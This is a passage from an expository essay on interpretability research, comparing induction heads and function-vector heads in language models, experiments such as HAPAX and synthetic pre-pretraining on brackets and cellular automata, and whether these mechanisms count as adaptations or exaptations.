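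function-vector score = p(right answer, with the replacement) − p(right answer, without it)

In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score.

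When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction heads in general an effect that came from a few heads that score highly on both measures.

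The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed with size. Each kind of head therefore seems to matter most for a different measure.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures where it attends on random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selecting and testing heads, which guards against heads that suit only the selection tasks. But heads selected for helping with some few-shot tasks will tend to matter for others too. The more informative result is that a larger model can lose many of its induction heads and still learn from examples.

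Function-vector heads may also be of more than one kind. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates them into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, but the same heads could support the right answer on another task.

The importance of induction heads also depends on the model's design. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied two unusual designs in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. A grown model starts with few layers and gains more during training by duplicating blocks of layers. A looped model runs the same block several times. In both, ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more than it did in an ordinary model, though function-vector heads remained important.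 Most strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that already did induction early in training. This is a literal form of extension, since the added layers started as copies of layers that already worked.

### From copying tokens to encoding tasks

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, sometimes as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. As their function-vector scores rose, their induction scores fell. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

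They favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone. A head first learns to copy, which is simple and makes it easier to learn the harder job of encoding a task, and the better mechanism then replaces the simpler one. They call this a conjecture. Alternatively, they suggest, these heads may do both jobs, or several, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is divided. They consider this less likely because heads with a high function-vector score and a low induction score are still important for few-shot accuracy. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

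There are further reasons for caution:

- The top 2 per cent of heads is a **small sample**, at about one head in the smallest Pythia model and 20 in the largest.
- That the change **never goes the other way** is less surprising than it sounds. Induction heads appeared some 15,000 steps before function-vector heads, so few heads had the chance to make the opposite change.
- The function-vector score depends on **what later layers do** with a head's output. A head could encode the task early and score poorly until the rest of the model learned to use the information. The fall in the induction score is better evidence that the head itself changed, since it measures only where the head attends.

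Induction heads also lose their role in other ways. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each across ten checkpoints. The induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped little with those present at the end of training (Jaccard index 0.29 to 0.33). Some early heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and ablation showed that these no longer contributed to copying. Others became duplicate-token heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit, and still contributed to copying.

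If so many heads stop doing induction, some function-vector heads will be former induction heads by chance. The stepping-stone account requires former induction heads to be more common among function-vector heads than among other heads in the same layers. It also requires the new mechanism to build on the old one. Ordinary training can't add heads, so a mechanism that forms late has to form in existing ones, whatever they were doing before. If training erases a head's old operation and replaces it with a new one, the head has changed roles, but only its capacity has been exapted.

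Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the idea by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. Two groups have since intervened on training, and their results appear to disagree.

### Deleting and duplicating repetitive text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that cause induction heads to form. They used influence functions, a way of estimating how a model would differ if one sample had counted for more. For a sample z and a particular head, the estimate is

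influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only. ∇L(z) describes how learning from z would change those weights, and ∇f describes how such changes would affect f, a measure of how well the head performs its function. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss and accounts for some weight changes affecting the loss more than others.

The samples with the most influence on induction heads were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, program code, database records, and junk such as "Aczg" repeated many times. The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The samples that mattered for one induction head mostly mattered for the others too.

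Chen and colleagues then retrained four Pythia models, of 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. The heads formed later or more weakly when they stopped the models from learning from the influential samples (at most 10 per cent of the data), and sooner when they inserted extra copies. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Artificial text imitating the repetitive patterns raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16 per cent. Artificial data can produce induction heads even without any natural text.

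No particular sample was essential. The influential samples were spread evenly through training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in one stretch of training. They eventually reached similar scores with or without the masking.

In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads are a basis of in-context learning. But they measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, which is a version of the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. They also intervened on the data, not on the heads, and acknowledge that something else in the data could have affected both the heads and in-context learning.

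### Training without the benefit of copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested few-shot learning directly. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one with a method they call HAPAX. (A *hapax legomenon* is a word that occurs only once in a text.) HAPAX leaves out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. If the pair "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred in the context, the model still reads the next "Dursley" after "Mrs" but learns nothing from predicting it. The loss is

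L = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over t in U

where U is the set of positions whose pair (xₜ₋₁, xₜ) is new in the context. This removed 31.7 per cent of tokens from the loss.

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Şahin and colleagues ruled out the smaller number of tokens as the cause by training a control with equally many tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the HAPAX model.

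They then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. They also ran a second version in which the examples never contained the right answer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Kind of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
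|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

So few-shot accuracy was hardly lower overall. When the examples didn't include the answer, accuracy began to rise at about the same point in training in both models. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them still reduced its accuracy. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, as did two more runs at the smaller size.

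The HAPAX results do not show that the method makes models better at few-shot learning, because its masking rule discourages copying rather than just leaving it untrained. The loss counts a token only if the pair it forms with the preceding token is new, so the token that followed last time is always wrong where the loss applies. A model can lower this loss by avoiding that token, and the HAPAX model seems to have learned to do so. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model.

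In the version of the test where the right answer may appear in the examples, a model that avoids repeating the examples' answers is at a disadvantage, and one that copies them is sometimes right by luck. That probably explains the large gap on classifying passages. In the version where the right answer never appears in the examples, avoiding their answers helps because all of them are wrong.

The fairest comparison is on tasks where answers seldom repeat, so that the two versions hardly differ. These are the translation tasks and the tasks about word forms and meanings, and HAPAX did better on both. It put verbs into the past tense correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model. Avoiding the answers in the examples may still have helped HAPAX a little. But a model that couldn't learn from examples would be unlikely to score this well, and going from one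 example to five improved HAPAX's accuracy on most tasks.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The disagreement arises mostly because the results use different measures. In the HAPAX model, the token-loss difference got worse during training, even though few-shot accuracy improved. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

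The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mainly a rise in copying. When Chen and colleagues changed the amount of repetitive text, induction heads formed at a different speed, and a measure dominated by copying changed with them. Their result does not imply that few-shot accuracy on tasks like naming capitals would also have changed.

HAPAX did not remove induction altogether, though. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, usually rising suddenly and then declining. In the HAPAX model only one did, after a gradual rise. The experiment therefore shows that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, but it leaves open whether function-vector heads can form in a model without induction.

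Tracking the HAPAX model's function-vector heads through training would help show whether they developed from induction heads. If they never had even a moderate prefix-matching score, they can't have developed that way. The two models began with the same random weights, so one could also check whether the same heads end up encoding tasks in both.

The masking covers only exact pairs, so the model could still benefit from matching "Greece: Athens" with "Egypt: Cairo", the looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. A stricter version of HAPAX also masks pairs that merely resemble an earlier pair, which excludes 52.5 per cent of tokens. When the answer was kept out of the examples, its average accuracy was 12.8 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for the ordinary model, although it was better at translation. The lower average could mean that few-shot learning benefits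 from loose matching, but it could equally result from learning from less than half of the tokens. There was no control with as many tokens masked at random.

Some of the induction that remains under HAPAX may be a by-product of previous-token heads, which are useful not only for copying but also for joining the pieces of a word. These heads mark each position with the token before it, and a later head may match those marks without being trained to do so. Şahin and colleagues tested this by taking the output of an early layer, which contained the marks, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserting it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training.

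This weak matching is a good candidate for a spandrel. In ordinary training, the gradient may then strengthen it because copying lowers the loss. But calling every such case an exaptation would make the term too broad. Everything in a network starts from random weights, so almost any mechanism would qualify.

### Heads that copy whole words

Exact copying deals with one token at a time, but many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the whole word. To identify these heads, they patched a head's output into a scrambled prompt just before the word was due and measured the probability of the word's *second* token. An ordinary induction head should raise only the first token's probability, so a head that also raises the second's must be passing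 on something about the whole word.

Concept induction heads differ from token induction heads in where they attend. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", a token induction head attends to the word's first token, while a concept induction head attends to its last, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. In the four models studied, heads' scores for these two behaviors were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

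Ablating heads in Llama-2-7B disrupted the two routes separately. Without its top token heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still translate and give synonyms. Without its top concept heads, it became much worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy random tokens. It could copy lists of English words in either case. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

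Concept heads and function-vector heads affect different parts of a translation. When Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they patched function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model gave the same word in a different language. The two categories overlap, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models is also the strongest function-vector head.

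The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may have been a concept head. It copied random tokens, which passed their test for induction, but it also tracked the meaning of words across languages.

Concept heads might also have developed from token heads. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also damages translation, so that model may not have fully separated the two routes. Concept heads also formed under HAPAX, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. But HAPAX still allows a model to learn from the first token of a repeated word when the preceding token differs, so some benefit from copying words remained.

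### What descends from copying

The evidence that induction heads are adaptations for predicting repeated text is unusually direct. They appear sooner when the text is more repetitive, and most do not appear when predicting repeats no longer lowers the loss. This comes close to Wright's formula, since the heads are there because they copy. Two other methods that Şahin and colleagues tried before HAPAX also support this. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads but still rewarded correct copying, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of induction heads as they formed, a smaller model developed three times as many.

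The token-loss difference also comes largely from copying, at least during its abrupt early rise. Few-shot accuracy on tasks that need more than copying does not depend on that rise. This accuracy develops even in models that copy poorly, and in ordinary models it relies mainly on heads other than induction heads.

The history of the function-vector heads is harder to settle. In the Pythia models, many of them began as induction heads. HAPAX shows that a differently trained model can develop them without first developing many strong induction heads, but exaptation is a claim about how a mechanism did arise, even if it could have arisen another way. If feathers had evolved for flight in some other lineage without ever providing warmth, the history of birds would be the same.

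Evidence that these heads kept something from their earlier role is missing, but Şahin and colleagues have one relevant result. Ablating just the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but affected the HAPAX model less. Few-shot learning in ordinary models may therefore rely on the marking step of the induction circuit, even where it no longer relies on the copying step. But previous-token heads serve many purposes, so removing them might damage almost anything the model does. Testing the same ablation on tasks without examples would show how specific the effect is.

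The answer also depends on how one describes the later role. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a finding that function-vector heads are largely the same as "symbolic induction" heads, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA whatever words fill it. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a function vector for ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the symbolic induction heads were ablated, and for the pattern ABB the ablation made no difference. The vector can therefore supply most or all of what those heads normally contribute. If encoding a task is a kind of induction, the heads may have widened their old role instead of taking on a new one.

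However, two circuits can have a similar structure without one having developed from the other. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes attention heads that help models continue a series of sums in which every answer is one too high. These heads are arranged like an induction circuit but pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token, and they are distinct from the function-vector heads. They could have developed from induction heads, or training could have produced the same arrangement independently. Tracking them across an open model's training checkpoints would show whether they ever copied tokens.

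## Brackets and cellular automata: mechanisms whose origin is known

It is hard to say what function-vector heads first formed to do, because copying and more abstract inference both help a model predict ordinary text at the same time. Researchers can avoid this problem with pre-pretraining, in which they train a model briefly on artificial data, such as strings of brackets, before training it on natural language. A mechanism that forms in the first stage can't have formed because it helped predict natural language, since the model hasn't seen any yet. This makes pre-pretraining the cleanest design for studying exaptation. If a mechanism from the first stage seems to help with language later, researchers still need to check whether it is the same mechanism and whether its role is new.

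### Brackets before text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages. They expected a language to help most if it contained hierarchical dependencies, as human language does, and if a transformer could learn its rule well enough to handle longer strings than it saw in training. To judge the second condition, they used C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs transformers can always carry out. A C-RASP program can check strings in 1-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck by counting how many brackets of each kind are open. It cannot check k-Dyck, where brackets must also close in the right order, or the copying language ww.

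They trained Pythia-160M on one of these languages for between 500 and 4,000 steps, then on web text for 10,000 steps (about 665 million tokens). The languages with more than one kind of bracket had 64. The table gives the final loss on held-out text, with the best first-stage length for each artificial language and a first stage of 500 steps for the other kinds of data.

| First stage | Rule | Example | Loss on text |
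|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.780 |
| 1-Dyck | One kind of bracket, and every bracket closes | ((())) | 3.760 |
| k-Dyck | Several kinds, properly nested | ([{}]) | 3.743 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Several kinds, which may cross | ([{])} | 3.741 |
| ww | A string followed by its copy | 123123 | 3.792 |
| More web text | | | 3.754 |
| Random integers | | | 3.798 |
| Random binary digits | | | 3.810 |

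Training first on random strings left the model worse off than skipping the first stage, so extra training steps alone do not explain the benefit. The simple statistics of bracket strings do not explain it either. Hu and colleagues generated three imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that ignored its rule but matched how often single brackets, pairs or triples occurred. All three did worse than the real strings, and the one that matched only single brackets did worst.

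In a larger test, they trained Pythia-1B on 1.63 billion tokens of text. When they trained the model on crossing brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, including roughly 30 million tokens of brackets, which is about 33 per cent fewer tokens.

The evidence that brackets teach a model about grammar specifically is weaker. Hu and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", and checked whether they assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Crossing brackets raised the 160M model's accuracy from 71.0 to 71.8 per cent, a gain within the reported uncertainty of about one point. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects the grammatical explanation but agrees that the benefit persists in larger models.

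### Do the bracket heads survive?

A lower loss on text doesn't show that the model reuses anything it learned from brackets. Hu and colleagues tested this by pruning, in three steps:

1. **Find the heads that brackets need.** After the first stage, they removed attention heads from the model while keeping its loss on k-Shuffle Dyck as low as possible. They stopped when half of the heads were left.
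2. **Train on text.** They went back to the complete model and trained it on text in the usual way.
3. **Keep only those heads.** In the finished model, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, then measured performance on text and on the pairs of sentences. They compared this with keeping random sets of the same size, and with keeping only the heads that brackets had not needed.

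The heads selected on brackets did better than both alternatives, and their difference from random sets was statistically significant (p far below 0.001). These heads did not match the complete model, so other heads matter for text too. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model continues to use the subnetwork it built for brackets.

The paper plots the scores without listing them, and a very small probability does not mean a large effect. The random sets were also not matched by layer. If heads in certain layers matter for any kind of data, a set chosen for brackets may contain more of them than a random set does. Training a second model on text alone, from the same random starting weights, and keeping the same heads would test this. Those heads would never have been trained on brackets, so any advantage they still had would have to come from their location.

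The test also doesn't show whether the heads still do what they did for brackets. Training on text might have changed their operation, so that the model reused only their capacity. There is some indirect evidence against this. When Hu and colleagues reduced the model to its bracket heads, it lost more accuracy on word forms than on syntax and meaning, as one would expect if these heads still deal with structure. But the first stage had also improved the complete model's accuracy on word forms, so its benefits extend beyond what the bracket heads do.

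### Cellular automata

Cellular automata are much less like language than brackets, which open and close as clauses do. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network calculates the update.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. Each sequence had its own update network with random weights, and the researchers discarded sequences that were too regular. They divided each grid into 36 blocks of four cells and treated each block as a token. The model read one grid after another, so it had to infer the update rule from earlier grids to predict later ones.

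After 164 million tokens of this data, they trained the models on text, mathematics or code. They reinitialised the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), because a block of cells has no counterpart in English. The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
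|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| k-Dyck | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

In the main results, which include a model with 3 billion parameters, a first stage of training on automata lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent and let models reach the baseline's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. It also did better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, almost ten times as much data.

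The benefit of training on cellular automata first depends on the particular arrangement of the weights, not just their size. Lee and colleagues tested this with a model of 400 million parameters, whose perplexity on web text was 17.83 without the first stage and 16.32 with it. Perplexity was 17.77 when the model started from random weights with the same simple statistics as the automata-trained ones, and 17.81 when the starting weights were set by a formula that imitates attention patterns common in trained transformers. Neither control recovered more than about 4 per cent of the improvement.

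To find out which weights matter, the researchers reset some parts of the model to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage for both web text and code. Keeping the MLP blocks and the normalisation layers (which rescale activations) made no real difference for code and was slightly harmful for web text. Most of what transfers in these models is therefore in the attention layers.

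### Induction-like heads before any language

Lee and colleagues also looked for the matching step of induction. They used the same test as earlier studies, a random sequence followed by its copy, but with automaton tokens. They subtracted from each head's score its attention to the same positions when the second half did not repeat the first. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads above a threshold as models with random weights.

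The threshold was the 99th percentile of scores in the random models. By definition, about 1 per cent of their heads exceeded it, so the 22-fold increase means roughly 22 per cent of heads in the trained models did. Many of these heads may match only weakly, since a threshold based on random weights is presumably low. The test also measures only matching, not copying.

The researchers ran this test before training the models on any language, so it shows that training on automata can produce induction-like heads, but not that the heads survive training on text or that the lower perplexity depends on them. Ablating these heads in the finished model, with random heads from the same layers ablated separately as a control, would test both.

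The first stage does, however, have a lasting effect on attention. After training on text, the model without a first stage attended to distant tokens in its early layers and nearby ones in its later layers, while the model that had started with automata did the reverse. The first stage therefore led the model to a different solution as well as speeding up its learning.

### When MLP blocks get in the way

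Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, show more directly that part of what a model learns in the first stage can hinder it in the second. They trained very small transformers on simple algorithms and then on a recall task, in which the model is given 30 pairs of markers and values and must output the value for one marker. Without a first stage, accuracy was 11.3 per cent. After a first stage of removing duplicates from lists, it was 18.9 per cent if they kept all the weights, but 88.9 per cent if they kept only the attention layers and reset the rest. After a first stage of copying lists, accuracy was 80 percentage points higher if they kept only the attention layers than if they kept everything.

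So the attention layers had learned something useful for recall, but what the MLP blocks had learned prevented the model from using it. A researcher who kept all the weights and saw little improvement could wrongly conclude that the first stage had produced nothing reusable.

For natural language, though, Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only the MLP blocks worked better than keeping only attention, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had found. In models about the size of GPT-2 small, one that kept only its MLP blocks needed 42 per cent of the usual amount of web text to match the baseline, compared with 55 per cent for one that kept everything. Attention mattered more for computer code without comments.

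The two studies used models of different sizes and different artificial data. Jiang and colleagues used short exercises such as sorting and merging lists. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Resetting weights is also a crude test, because it breaks up parts that trained together. An attention head may depend on the output of a particular MLP block and do nothing useful once that block's weights are random. "Attention transfers" is therefore a finding about certain models and data, not yet a general rule about where reusable mechanisms are.

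### Too long, too late, or the wrong exercise

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, each language that helped had an optimal duration for the first stage of training, after which more brackets made the model worse at text. For crossing brackets, the best duration was the shortest they tried, 500 steps. This is probably because the model becomes increasingly specialised for brackets, as the MLP blocks in the recall experiment had for lists.

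This makes longer studies harder to interpret. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) compared several first stages of about 2.5 billion tokens each, roughly 80 times as long as the best bracket stage in the earlier study. They then trained models of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text.

| First stage | Perplexity on text | Accuracy on 17 language tasks (%) |
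|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3 |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3 |
| Sorting and similar exercises | 11.088 | 76.8 |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4 |

The improvement in perplexity had shrunk to less than 1 per cent. Logical derivations raised accuracy on the tasks considerably, while sorting and similar exercises did not raise it. Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first stage had reached 80 per cent, which favours those models over the baseline. The brackets and exercises may have done poorly because training on them went on too long.

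Lee and colleagues saw no such shrinkage when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens, but that is only about 33 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about 400 in Cheng and colleagues' study. The benefit may fade once a model has had plenty of text for its size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) supports this. It found that brackets and automata can help when there is little training on text, but help less as the amount grows. It also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training first on artificial data never beat training only on text. That contradicts the 33 per cent saving in tokens, and it isn't clear why. The disagreement matters less for exaptation than for engineering, because a mechanism can carry over from brackets to text even if using the same computation to train only on text would have built a better one.

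Timing also matters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use a stack, a memory that always returns the most recently added item, before training them on text. This improved the models' scores on questions that require several dependent steps by up to 3.9 points out of 100, but did not improve their perplexity on text. The stack training helped less when they inserted it partway through the text training, and not at all when it came afterwards. Adding more rounds of stack training to the initial one had mixed effects.

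The results suggest that training on text builds on mechanisms the model already has, so a mechanism has to be present early for others to form around it. If the stack exercise simply gave the model a tool, one might expect it to be useful whenever it was added. Late practice might also damage what the model has learned from text. In a controlled test with four-step questions, models that practised last did worse than models that never practised. Shinnick and colleagues did not examine which components changed, so they can't separate these explanations.

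The choice of exercise also mattered. The researchers gave other models the same sequences of operations but had them treat the memory as a queue, which returns the oldest item first. If a model adds A and B, removes an item and then adds C, a stack holds A and C, while a queue holds B and C. Models trained first on queues did worse on the questions than models that started from random weights, even though their loss on text was similar.

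### How finely to describe a role

Suppose a head formed because it helped to predict closing brackets, and it now helps to predict verbs. Whether this is an exaptation depends on the description of its role:

| Description of the role | On brackets | On text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which bracket closes next | Yes | Hardly ever | Exaptation |
| Tracking earlier items that later ones depend on | Yes | Yes | The same role on new material |
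| Lowering the loss on the next token | Yes | Yes | The same role, as for every useful part |

The last description is clearly too broad, but choosing between the other two is harder. Looking at the activity that a mechanism contributes to was enough to decide the heron's case. It isn't enough here, because predicting text could be a new activity, as fishing was for the heron, or the old activity in new surroundings, as when birds that evolved over forests begin to fly over the sea. Flying over the sea doesn't make those birds' wings an exaptation.

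The failures of transfer help show which differences between exercises matter. Predicting the second half of a ww string requires tracking earlier items that later ones depend on, yet ww did not lower the loss on text. The queue also requires this tracking, but it did not help with multi-step questions. "Tracking dependencies" is therefore too broad a description of what transfers, while "matching nested pairs" is too narrow, since crossing brackets worked as well as nested ones. For brackets, the best description may be something in between, such as keeping count of what is still open.

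One weakness of this method is that an exercise may fail to help because the model never learned it properly, rather than because its mechanism has the wrong role. Hu and colleagues explain the failure of ww this way, whose rule no C-RASP program can express. Automata, which have nothing to open or close, helped with text more than brackets did. Different first stages may produce different mechanisms that are useful for different reasons, so there may be no single description of what carries over.

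The two main cases probably deserve different verdicts. If an induction-like head from the automata survives, it can do exactly the same matching with words, and for the same purpose, since what followed a token before is a good guide to what will follow it now. That is the same role on new material. One further result fits this reading. Lee and colleagues translated text into the automaton's tokens and gave it to a model that had trained only on automata. Early in that training, the model got better at predicting the text, so some of what it had learned already worked on language before any language training. (It may only have learned that tokens tend to recur, and the improvement did not last.)

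The bracket heads are a better candidate for true exaptation. A closing bracket only completes an earlier one, whereas a verb has its own meaning and takes only its form from the subject. If a head that once counted open brackets now helps with grammar, its role would have changed even when described fairly generally. But this is still a conjecture, because nobody has compared what any one of these heads does before and after training on text.

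Researchers could follow the bracket heads through checkpoints of the second stage, when the model trains on text, to see whether their old operation is reused or reshaped. Suppose a head attends from a closing bracket to its opening partner. If it attends from verbs to their subjects as soon as the model has learned usable word embeddings, and its own weights have barely changed, then the old operation was general enough to cover both. If it does so only after its weights have changed a good deal, then training on text has reshaped it for a new role.

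## When a mechanism's present role explains how it arose

In the bracket experiments, researchers know what a mechanism first did because they chose the data it formed on. More often they have only a finished model, and they infer where a component came from by looking at what it does now. If R is the component's present role, the inference goes like this:

1. The component does R.
2. Doing R lowers the loss.
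3. Therefore, the component formed because it does R.

The third statement can be false even when the first two are true. If the number head in the essay-marking model formed in pretraining, for example, it formed before the model had any essays to mark. Gould and Vrba wanted a separate word for such cases because they thought people rarely consider an idea that has no name.

The argument also needs the premise that R was lowering the loss while the component was forming, and that the component would not have formed otherwise. The essay-marking model fails the first condition. A head in a base model that serves both verbs and pronouns might fail only the second. Handling pronouns could have lowered the loss the whole time the head was forming, even though handling verbs alone would have produced the same head.

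The second part is a little too strict. Suppose that verbs alone would have produced the head, and so would pronouns alone. Then neither passes, because the head would still have formed if either one were missing, but it's more sensible to say that the head formed for both than that it formed for no reason.

### Saphra's case against studying only finished models

In "Interpretability Creationism", a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra uses the title phrase for the practice of explaining a model only from its final state. She argues that without the model's history, it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

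Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, illustrates this with the prinia, an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each individual. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the prinia tell its own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in its nest. Later evidence supported him. The birds that parasites like the cuckoo finch prefer have more individual markings than other birds, and markings are more elaborate on continents where parasites have been around for longer. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, it gradually loses its markings. The island evidence is the most convincing because it shows what happens when the supposed reason for the markings is gone.

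Ablating a component in a finished model can't show whether its present role explains how it arose, and Saphra describes two ways the result can mislead. A component may no longer be useful, but removing it still does damage because it has become entangled with other components that cancel out its effects. Or a component may do nothing now but have been essential earlier, just as webbing for gliding may have to evolve before wings.

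Saphra distinguished between how a model works, which most researchers study, and why it works that way (*To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Quanta Magazine, September 2025). She gave the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Classifiers do better when researchers stop these neurons from forming, even though they look essential. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-authored, cites a follow-up study that found networks need such neurons only briefly, early in training. They may be vestigial in a finished classifier.

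Saphra's position is more moderate than her slogan, because she accepts that some claims can be supported without studying a model's training history, such as that a neuron activates on a certain kind of text. She also says that observing training isn't enough to establish causes without experiments. Studying training history is also difficult in practice, because companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and even more rarely share several runs of a large model.

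She told Quanta that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together. That is reasonable for an adaptation, but an exapted structure exists before it takes on its new role, sometimes long before. A gap between the two therefore isn't evidence against the structure being responsible for the function.

### Exaptation relative to a period

Even a complete history might not separate adaptations from exaptations if every history includes a change of role. Dennett (1995) made this objection to Gould in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. He argued that because "no function is eternal", anyone who traces an adaptation back far enough will find that it developed from something with another use or no use. Every adaptation is then also an exaptation, and the new word adds nothing to what biologists already accepted.

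Larson and colleagues agree that this makes the term redundant in most of biology. They would keep it for cases where someone deliberately gives something a new function, as in animal breeding and technology. Fine-tuning is hard to classify by that rule, because engineers choose the new task but gradient descent usually determines which components serve it.

Neural networks face the same difficulty, because every component starts as random weights. The solution is to say which period the claim covers. The biologist George Williams makes this point in Edge's *Stephen Jay Gould*. A bird's wing was first a fin and then a leg. It is an adaptation for flight, but it is also an exaptation for flight if the account starts when the limb was used for walking. Similarly, the number head could be an adaptation for choosing verbs if the period is pretraining, and an exaptation for marking errors if the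 period runs from the base model to the fine-tuned one. If engineers then trained the model on harder essays, the head might get better at helping to mark errors, which would count as strengthening.

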